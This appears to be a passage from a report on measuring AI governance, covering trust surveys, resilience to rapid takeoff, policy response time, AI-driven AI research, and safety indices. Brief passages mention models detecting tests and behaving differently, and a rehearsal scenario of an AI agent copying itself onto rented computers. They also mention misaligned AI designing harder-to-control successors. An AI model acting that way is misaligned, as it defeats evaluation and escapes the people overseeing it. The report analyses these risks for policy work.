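Seventy percent of respondents said AI needs regulation. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share was 71 percent each year. International law was the most popular form of regulation, favoured by 76 percent, and majorities also supported regulation by governments, by industry and by a dedicated regulator. Only 43 percent considered existing rules and safeguards adequate.

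That last figure is weak evidence about the rules themselves, because 83 percent of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. People in the European Union were no more likely than those in other advanced economies to know of such rules or to consider them adequate. The EU AI Act's first obligations began to apply in February 2025, after the survey had closed.

People who considered the rules adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match). Gillespie and colleagues rank confidence in institutions as the strongest predictor of trust, but they caution that a single round of survey answers can't establish cause. Better rules might increase trust, or trusting people might assume that the rules are good.

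### Trust in AI, in companies and in regulators

Surveys of public trust in AI often measure different things. In the United States, YouGov (2026) asked how much people trust AI itself. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about their confidence in companies and in the government. In *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the polling firm Ipsos reported on both in 30 countries.

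| Survey | Object of trust | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | AI systems | Their own willingness to "trust AI systems" and rely on them | 46% willing |
| YouGov | AI | How much they trust AI | 58% of Americans not much or not at all |
| Ipsos | Companies | Whether companies that use AI will protect their data | 48% trust them |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Companies | "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" | About 60% of Americans have little or no confidence |
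| Ipsos | Own government | Whether it will regulate AI responsibly | 54% trust it |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US government | "The U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% of Americans have little or no confidence |

The wording of a question can change which institution people appear to trust more. Ipsos found more trust in governments than in companies. Gillespie and colleagues found the opposite when they asked about confidence in each to "develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". In advanced economies, 64 percent had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies and 58 percent in their government. In emerging economies, the figures were 84 and 65 percent. Both surveys may be right, since someone can trust a government to write rules for AI but not to build it. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* describes a survey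 with more specific questions about how likely government agencies are to meet six expectations when they use AI, such as reducing costs and protecting personal information.

Even trust in a company depends on the task. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked Americans whom they trust to use AI responsibly, then subtracted the share who distrust each group from the share who trust it. The result was +16 for respondents themselves, −14 for AI companies, and lower still for the federal government.

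These measures also change independently. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 percent, while distrust of companies stayed at about 60 percent. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) finds that Democrats now doubt the government more than Republicans do, the reverse of 2024. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so the answers probably reflect which party is in power as well as how well the government regulates. Meanwhile, the share of people worldwide who think the benefits of AI products outweigh their drawbacks rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

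Confidence in regulators varies widely by country. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 81 percent of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 percent in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. A government that wants to use trust as a measure has to decide whom people should trust, and to do what, before it can interpret a rise or fall.

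### O'Neill's objection to more trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued, in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and in later talks, that the aim should be for people to trust those who are trustworthy and refuse trust to those who aren't, rather than to trust more. The clients of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran an enormous fraud, were ruined because they trusted him. For O'Neill, being trustworthy means being competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. One can sensibly trust a teacher to teach a class but not to drive the school bus, so a poll about trust in "teachers" in general reveals little.

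Institutions should therefore work on deserving trust and give people evidence they can check, then leave them to decide whether to trust. One objection is that hardly anyone can check an AI system, so most people will have to rely on somebody else's judgment. O'Neill accepts that they need help from independent experts, but part of the problem remains because they must then decide which experts to trust.

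Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the problem to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones discount them all equally. If buyers can't distinguish a carefully tested AI system from one that is merely advertised as safe, careful developers gain little from their extra work. Even professional investors struggle. In a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73 percent thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

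### A measure of well-placed trust

Suppose one medical advice tool is right 95 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and 75 percent of each tool's users trust it. A survey would report average trust of 75 percent, which looks healthy even though people trust the less accurate tool as much as the more accurate one.

To derive a better measure, let G be the share of users who trust the good tool and B the share who trust the bad one. With equal numbers of users:

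average trust = (G + B) / 2

This rises when more people trust the bad tool, so it counts a mistake as progress. A user's trust is well placed if they trust the good tool or distrust the bad one. The share of users who do so is:

well-placed trust = (G + (1 − B)) / 2 = ½ + (G − B) / 2

How well placed users' trust is therefore depends only on the difference, G − B. If it is 1, everyone's trust is well placed. If it is 0, as in the example, users do no better than by tossing a coin. Advertising that raised trust in both tools to 85 percent would raise average trust but leave the difference at zero.

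Suppose a reliable quality label raises trust in the good tool to 90 percent and cuts trust in the bad one to 30 percent. Each tool has 2,000 users, each user gets one answer, and only those who trust the tool act on its answer.

| | Average trust | Difference (G − B) | Right answers acted on | Wrong answers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 75% | 0 | 2,325 | 675 |
| After the label | 60% | 0.6 | 2,070 | 330 |

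Average trust falls by 15 points, but people act on half as many wrong answers. They also act on 255 fewer right answers. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the net result improves from −375 (2,325 − 4 × 675) to +750.

The stakes also determine which tools count as bad. At that ratio, a tool is worth trusting only if it is right more than 80 percent of the time. For film recommendations, where a wrong answer does little harm, even the 60 percent tool would be worth using, and a fall in trust in it would be a loss. The difference between G and B also doesn't show the level of trust, since it is 0.2 whether they are 90 and 70 percent or 30 and 10 percent. An agency should therefore publish G and B as well.

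Calculating the difference requires two kinds of data about the same named tools: how many users trust each one, and how often each is right on the tasks people use it for. About 1,000 respondents per tool would give a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. The Melbourne survey provides neither kind of data because it asked about kinds of AI rather than particular products. Data on how often a tool is right is harder to get. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour, so a tool may do better in the test than in use.

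Recording what people do would be better still. Two-thirds of the employees in the Melbourne survey said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. Many people evidently act with more trust than they express. A company could measure this directly by comparing how often its users accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones.

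### Stable and unstable trust in a model

Even well-placed trust might not last. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) built a mathematical model of how public trust and controversies over AI affect each other. In their model, a high-trust society can be unstable and a low-trust one can be stable, though nobody has yet observed this in a real society.

A version with one typical person shows how it works:

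next trust = a × trust + (1 − a) × starting trust − b × controversy

next controversy = μ + memory of past trust and controversies

In the first equation, *a* is the weight of other people's opinions, (1 − *a*) that of the person's own starting view, and *b* the damage that controversy does to trust. In the second, μ is the normal level of controversy. The memory fades by a factor γ each period, while current controversy adds to it in proportion to β. Trust also adds a little to it, in proportion to α, because people pay more attention to the failures of something they rely on.

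When α and *b* are small and memories fade slowly, γ + β approximately determines whether the society is stable. If the sum is below 1, the effect of a scandal shrinks each period and eventually disappears. If it is above 1, the effect grows as controversies set off more controversies. After 20 periods, only about 4 percent of a shock remains in a society where the sum is 0.85, while the shock has grown by almost half in one where it is 1.02. Starting trust affects where trust settles but not whether it recovers, so either society could have more trust.

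Lai and colleagues also simulated ten people in three kinds of network: one with random links, one split into two echo chambers, and one centred on a single influential person. Echo chambers kept the two groups' levels of trust further apart, but the boundary between stability and collapse was nearly the same in all three networks. This similarity holds when memory dominates, but the type of network can matter more under other settings.

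The main result follows from the choice of linear equations, so it is less surprising than it sounds. In any linear system, changing a constant such as starting trust moves the resting point without affecting the speed of return. If people with high trust felt more betrayed by a scandal, *b* would rise with trust, and the speed of return would then depend on the level of trust. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their equations are linear and that they haven't estimated the parameters from data.

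To test the model, researchers would need to question the same people about the same institution many times, perhaps monthly, and combine their answers with a dated record of controversies. They could then estimate γ and β for several societies and see whether trust recovers at a speed unrelated to its level. The model also predicts that large and small shocks eventually fade at the same proportional rate, which would be easy to disprove. The Melbourne team's two surveys can't test the model because they were two years apart and sampled different people.

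A quick recovery in trust isn't always good news either. Lai and colleagues point out that trust may return because someone fixed the problem, or because the people it harmed gave up complaining.

### Why trust is still worth measuring

Trust is still worth measuring, and the simplest reason is consent. Many people can't opt out of the AI that a hospital or employer uses, and in a democracy their objections count even when the system works well. For measuring consent, the Melbourne survey's question about acceptance may be more useful than its questions about trust. Seventy-two percent accepted the use of AI at least moderately, while 46 percent were willing to trust it. Some who accepted it may only have been resigned to it, so researchers should also ask whether people feel they have a choice.

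Legitimacy is a related reason to measure trust. People are more likely to obey a regulator they believe has the right to make decisions, and a regulator that few people trust may struggle to keep its powers after an election. Low trust is a reason to find out what people object to, though it doesn't prove that the regulator is bad.

Trust also affects the other measures of governance. Counts of harm depend partly on people reporting problems, and few will report them if they expect nobody to act. New York City's hotline misdirected most of the test complaints about hiring software, and a real caller treated the same way would have had good reason not to try again. If complaints fall while trust in the regulator is also falling, the drop may reflect discouragement rather than safer AI.

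Finally, trust affects whether people follow advice. A regulator may need to tell millions of people to stop using a compromised chatbot. Because 67 percent of Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, many might ignore the warning. The most useful survey question would be specific, such as whether people would stop using a product if the regulator told them to. Researchers could compare the answers with what people do after a real warning.

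## Resilience to a rapid takeoff, measured before the event

Before a regulator can warn people about a dangerous AI system, someone has to notice the danger and decide what to do. How much time they have depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the transition from AI around human level to AI far beyond it. Until a takeoff happens, researchers can only measure how people perform in rehearsals and the capacities that would probably help a society cope.

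### How fast is fast

Definitions of a fast takeoff differ widely. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who puts it at minutes, hours or days, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts it at weeks or less. A limit of months or less makes more sense for governance, since few legislatures can pass a law in six months.

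One way to measure takeoff speed is an economic test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than 20 years to double. The test measures changes that people would feel, but economic statistics arrive late, and AI could become dangerous before it raises output much.

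Forecasters at the AI Futures Project measure the time between milestones instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group has a similar milestone for researchers, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and a later one for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

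The group's scenario *AI 2027* had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Milestones like fully automated coding are hard to date because no company is likely to test how it would manage without its engineers.

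A third option is to track an index that combines scores on many AI benchmarks. Results are available within weeks of a model's release. But a ten-point rise doesn't correspond to a fixed change outside the tests, and ten points near the top of the scale may matter far more than ten near the bottom.

### Resilience to what?

"Resilience to takeoff" has no agreed definition. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) points out that even "resilience" alone can mean an ability, a process or a result. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adds that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. Takeoff could bring several threats at once, including cyberattacks, engineered diseases, mass unemployment and AI that people can no longer control. A country with excellent hospitals might cope well with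 an engineered disease but badly with a cyberattack.

Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control in their framework but left it out because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. Measures are therefore least developed for the danger that most worries people who expect a fast takeoff.

Simons and colleagues also warn that resilience could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies already use the term when arguing against regulation, and it can shift responsibility onto the people who have to adjust to a product. One safeguard is to name the function, the shock and the standard. An exercise or a real attack could disprove, for example, the claim that card payments stay above 80 percent of normal during a month of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

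### The area of lost function

Engineers have a measure of resilience that works for any function with a normal level. Michel Bruneau and other earthquake engineers proposed it in 2003:

lost function = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt

Q(t) is a system's performance at time t, as a percentage of normal, and the integral adds up the shortfall from the shock until recovery. If performance drops at once and recovers at a steady rate, the shortfall forms a triangle on a graph, with an area of half the initial loss times the recovery time.

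Suppose one city's hospitals lose 40 points of function and recover steadily over 10 months. Their total loss is ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 point-months. Another city's hospitals lose only 20 points but take 30 months to recover, so their total loss is ½ × 20 × 30 = 300 point-months. The second city's total loss is 50 percent larger, even though its initial drop was half the size.

The area can also obscure how severe a loss is. A town that loses its whole water supply for three days loses 300 point-days, as does a town that loses 1 percent of its supply for 300 days. The first is an emergency and the second is barely noticeable, so a government should also set a minimum level for each essential function.

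| Function | What to record | How well the measure fits |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Share of demand met | Well |
| Payments | Share of attempted payments completed | Well |
| Emergency care | Share of patients treated within a target time | Fairly well, though a crisis changes who the patients are |
| Employment | Share of working-age people with jobs | Partly, because the old level may no longer be the goal |
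| Reliable public information | No accepted measure | Poorly |
| Human control of AI | No accepted measure | Poorly |

Ordinary failures provide data on the first few functions. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Regulators can compare such recoveries without waiting for advanced AI.

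Takeoff creates two difficulties that a computer failure does not. First, what counts as normal may change. Gandhi and colleagues describe a tension between preserving a system and transforming it, and a society that adapted well to AI might never return to its old pattern of work. Second, some losses may be permanent. If people permanently lost control of AI, the area would keep growing forever in every country, however well each had prepared. The area, like the speed of recovery in Lai and colleagues' model of trust, is informative only if recovery is possible.

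### How far AI advances while a government responds

Response time is easier to measure in advance. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then

growth before the response = 2^(response time / doubling time)

If a government needs 24 months to make policy and capability doubles every 12 months, capability grows 4-fold before the policy takes effect. If capability doubles every 3 months, it grows 256-fold. To hold growth to 4-fold in the second case, the government would have to make policy within 6 months.

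The most widely used doubling time is for the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, measures the length of a software task by how long people take to do it. The figure usually reported is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, this length had doubled about every 210 days historically, and every 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5.

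| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Hypothetical | 4-fold |
| 210 days | Historical trend in task length | 11-fold |
| 135 days | Task length in 2025 | 42-fold |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate, April 2026 | 64-fold |
| 3 months | Hypothetical | 256-fold |

Twenty-four months is fairly quick for a major law. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and its main high-risk rules will start to apply in December 2027, 80 months later. Even with a doubling time of 12 months, capability would grow about 100-fold over that period.

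The meaning of these numbers depends on which quantity is doubling. If it is the length of tasks AI can do, and that is now one hour, 4-fold growth extends it to half a working day and 256-fold growth to more than six working weeks. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what task length would let AI replace human engineers, or whether any would.

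They prefer to measure "uplift", how much faster engineers work with AI, and to double only the part above 1. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain would make them twice as fast. Doubling could also refer to computing power, the number of AI agents at work, or economic output. None of these measures danger. A model may pose little risk of helping someone make a weapon until it passes a certain level of skill, and then pose a great deal.

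A government can respond faster by shortening the time it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. An agency that already had the legal power to suspend a product might act within a month. If capability doubled every 3 months, it would grow by only 26 percent in that time. However, an agency that can act within days can also act on a false alarm.

### Scoring a country's capacities

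Gandhi and colleagues propose a broader assessment. They sort indicators into three groups and illustrate them with two kinds of threat.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability:** conditions that make a society more susceptible | Reliance on digital services, number and severity of past attacks | Population density, ordinary hospital capacity, presence of extremist groups |
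| **Coping capacity:** resources for response and recovery just after a shock | Incident response, number of security specialists, how widely organisations install patches | Emergency plans, trained responders, stockpiles of treatments |
| **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures to reduce risk | Training of new specialists, security standards, AI-based threat prediction | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, equipment standards, AI-based disease monitoring |

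A trial on Australia used only public data and did not attempt a total score. The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Many sources were international rankings, which can show that Australia is better prepared than its neighbours but not whether it is prepared enough. The trial still identified specific gaps, including in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and government security practices. A list of indicators may be more useful than a score for finding such gaps.

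The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for pandemic preparedness, and both then suffered badly from COVID-19. However, a 2023 study by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age and unreported deaths. The United States remained an exception. Two of the study's authors were leaders of the index. The index probably measured something useful, but it could not predict whether national leaders would use the capacity they had. Researchers could check it only because a pandemic occurred, and a takeoff may not allow a second attempt to prepare.

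Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could adjust their safeguards to how well prepared each country is. This seems risky for safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, since someone in a well-prepared country can use a model to attack a poorly prepared one.

Simons and colleagues apply the same three groups to companies that deploy AI agents, using Microsoft's public documents as a test case. A company adds to vulnerability when critical services depend on its agents, and to coping capacity when it gives customers tools to detect and stop failures. This assigns some responsibility to the firms that create the exposure. But public documents record what a company says it does, so a good result would still be evidence about outputs, not outcomes.

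### Net benefit and warning time

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a proposal published by the American research organisation RAND, treats resilience as a competitive advantage. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. If AI accidents become a normal part of life, the paper argues, a country should judge its success by net benefit, which is AI's benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption.

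Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from advanced AI. Country A starts two years earlier but loses $50 billion a year to accidents, while country B loses $25 billion a year. Six years after A starts, each has accumulated a net $300 billion (6 × $50 billion for A and 4 × $75 billion for B). From then on B is ahead, even though it developed the technology later.

This gives governments a selfish reason to prepare, which may persuade some that care little about safety. But net benefit can be measured only afterwards, and if harm is heavy-tailed, several good years are little help in predicting the next one. Jackson also deliberately concentrates on futures between radical abundance and human extinction, so his argument applies better to a long series of accidents than to a single rapid takeoff.

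*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It added societal resilience as a fourth area of research, alongside risk assessment, control and building reliable systems, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. It is a research agenda without scores or targets, but two of its findings suggest useful measures.

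One measure of resilience under real pressure is the time from discovering a software flaw to fixing it on most computers, which organisations can track every week. New AI models have abruptly increased the number of flaws that people find in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month and used to learn of 10. If it now learns of 110, its backlog grows by 90 every month.

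The second is the gap between the strongest models and those that anyone can download and modify, which the contributors put at 3 to 12 months. When a leading company's model gains a dangerous ability, society has roughly that long before people can use a similar model without the company's safeguards. A policy that takes 24 months would arrive 12 to 21 months late. Subtracting response time from warning time is perhaps the simplest measure of resilience to rapid progress, but it works only for dangers that someone notices in the first model.

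### What rehearsals can measure

Governments can also measure their response time in an exercise. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour simulation of a security incident involving AI, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. The agency used lessons from that exercise and a later one in a guide on sharing information about such incidents, which it published in January 2025. The AI Futures Project runs role-playing games about takeoff, in which participants act as governments and AI companies. The games can reveal mistaken assumptions but don't produce scores comparable between countries.

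A more measurable exercise might begin with a report that an AI agent has copied itself onto rented computers in another country. Observers would record how many hours pass before someone with authority learns of it, before that person makes a decision, and before the computers' operator confirms that it has shut them down. Repeating the exercise with different officials would show how reliable the result is. If one team takes 9 hours and another takes 90, the country's response time depends on who is on duty.

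The validity of such a test is harder to establish. Officials who know about an exercise in advance clear their diaries, and its designers can include only dangers they have thought of. Unannounced tests would help with the first problem. Asking outsiders to write the scenario, and keeping it secret from the organisers' colleagues, would help a little with the second.

Exercises also do little good if no one acts on the results. In 2016 the British government simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's preparations were not sufficient for a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived more than three years later, officials had carried out fewer than half of the recommendations. The share of recommendations completed within a year would be an easy measure to publish.

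### How much AI research AI is doing

Other indicators concern the speed of takeoff. If AI can do most AI research, it may help build better AI, which then does the research faster still. Companies have begun to publish figures on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the company's figures into inputs, process and outputs, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises them alongside a similar measure from Anthropic.

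| Indicator | Result | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | Researchers may have delegated different tasks |
| Their success on tasks that take 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October | The same |
| Daily agent runtime per OpenAI researcher | Up elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days | Long runs may produce little of use |
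| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Claude produced some of the ratings |

The choice of tasks can greatly change the measured success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. If these were the only two kinds of task, increasing the share of checks from 20 to 50 percent would raise overall success from 36 to 52 percent without any improvement in the agents. Repeating a fixed set of tasks each quarter would remove this problem, but developers might then train their models to do well on that set.

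Runtime has a similar weakness. OpenAI had earlier reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that this did not mean 3.1 times as much research. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, but researchers also had much more computing power. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on 4–8 hour tasks had required a person to intervene.

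The overall pace of progress is closer to what a government needs to know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure it. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

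Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

Even a company's own warning threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use if experts with access to internal data can't tell whether it has been crossed.

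### The case for a fast takeoff

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) treat METR's result as strong evidence that takeoff is near. They estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI). They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

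Their methods give median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on the same estimate from METR or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If the acceleration were 1.4 instead of 1.9 and AI still accounted for 80 percent of it, the factor would be about 1.3.

Three months before this result, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was too conservative, but they have not been able to establish why. Someone who trusted the model more could instead conclude that METR's estimate is too high.

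Lifland and colleagues doubt that companies will be able to align such a system, meaning make it reliably pursue what people intend. If a misaligned AI then designs its successors, each generation could be harder to control than the last. Stockpiles and backup systems would do little against an opponent that learns about them and plans around them, and a response that takes months could come too late. On this view, the ability to stop in time matters most, so they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

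### The case against it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They think policy should aim mainly for resilience, by which they mean acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because this creates single points of failure and leaves society unprepared if the restrictions fail.

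Their more recent paper, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), tests whether AI can do research without a clearly defined goal. They worked with the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers. AI agents received the papers' main research questions, thousands of dollars in computing credits and six days. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

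The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' records to find out why. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. When automated reviews identified problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

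Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew AI had written the work, and that their own views are well known. The results also depend on the software that organised the agents' work, so better software could change them without a better model.

Their more general argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

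overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes part of AI research 100 times as fast. If that part is half the work, research as a whole becomes only about twice as fast. If it is 90 percent, research becomes about 9 times as fast, and if it is 99 percent, about 50 times. For research as a whole to become 1.7 times as fast, AI must have accelerated at least 41 percent of the work. Much of the dispute is therefore about the last few percent, and about whether some tasks, such as waiting for experiments or building data centres, will remain hard to automate.

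Luuk makes a related argument about physical experiments. In his simulation, a highly intelligent agent needed about 95 times as long to finish its discoveries when each test took 100 times as long. That result follows mostly from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. The simulated agent also tries one idea at a time, whereas a real laboratory can run many tests in parallel. His finding about approvals is more useful. In a purely digital setting, a very intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten steps required slow authorisation. Luuk accepts that digital domains offer the weakest protection, and AI research is largely digital.

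### Indicators that both sides could use

The two sides agree on more of the evidence than their conclusions suggest. "Research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas, is central to Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, and Kapoor and Narayanan identified poor judgment in the agents' failures. Human researchers still seem to provide much of this taste. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the company's report credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

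Both sides would therefore learn from repeating the test on unpublished papers every few months, using more papers and including designers from each side. Kapoor and Narayanan already plan to repeat it and want to include collaborators who disagree with them. Steady failure would count against a takeoff in 2027, and a run of papers that experts accepted would undermine the claim that open-ended research is a lasting bottleneck, but neither result would show whether a society could cope with a takeoff.

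The best candidate for measuring resilience before a rapid takeoff is the time it takes to carry out a specific protective action, such as fixing a critical flaw, suspending a product or shutting down a group of agents. Supporters of general resilience want these times to be short because accidents will happen at any speed of progress, and people who expect a fast takeoff want the same because a pause requires someone who can carry it out.

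They would still disagree about how short the response time must be. Thirty days to stop a dangerous system might be adequate if AI advances over decades, but a takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky describes could be over by then. A government can start measuring its response time before settling that question. On either view, a response time of 24 months would be too long for a dangerous system that people could download within 12 months.

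## Using the measures to score, reward and judge governance

Crash rates, trust surveys and response times each measure one thing. People who govern AI often want to use such measures to compare two companies with a single score, set targets that companies must meet, or provide evidence that a law has worked. An accurate measure can still be poorly suited to these uses.

### How a composite index works

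A composite index combines several measures into one score. Its designers choose the measures, convert them to a common scale, weight them and add them up.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence the institute had collected by 3 June 2026 and graded the companies on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

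| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for "Current Harms" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades lose some detail because the institute rounds scores down. OpenAI has dropped from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 short of a C+. Alibaba's letter grade is at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain, yet its overall score is slightly lower.

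Twenty-eight of the 37 indicators cover practices, such as testing models before release, protecting whistleblowers and publishing safety plans. The institute describes the other nine, in the "Current Harms" domain, as demonstrated outcomes. Four of these are results on safety benchmarks, and most of the rest concern safeguards or policies. Only the indicator on major safety incidents deals directly with harm to people, and it also covers how the company responded. The institute accepts that the domain probably understates the extent of harm.

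The index therefore mainly measures practices, which suits its purpose. The Future of Life Institute wants to put reputational pressure on companies, and they can change their practices faster than their record of harm. But the overall grade could mislead a reader who took it for a measure of harm. Meta ranks above Z.ai overall but below it on "Current Harms". If that domain counted for roughly two-fifths of the total instead of a sixth, Z.ai would overtake Meta.

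Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company might disagree with that statement.

### Reporting what is missing

Companies control most of the evidence about their own practices, so a low grade can mean that a company is either careless or secretive. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (2026) addresses this by publishing several scores for each company. The index (AIPI) concerns how far the people affected by AI can shape its aims, data, safeguards and use. It gives equal weight to four pillars: participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Companies earn points only for practices that leave public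 evidence, so AIPI too scores practices, not outcomes.

Each indicator is worth up to one point. For each pillar, Mushkani calculates:

lower score = points earned / all indicators

known-only score = points earned / indicators with evidence

upper score = (points earned + indicators without evidence) / all indicators

Indicators without evidence count as zero in the lower score and as one point each in the upper score. Suppose a pillar has ten indicators, and a company earns 3.2 points on the four with evidence. Its lower score is 0.32, its known-only score 0.80 and its upper score 0.92. Mushkani also reports coverage, the share of indicators with evidence, which is 40 percent here.

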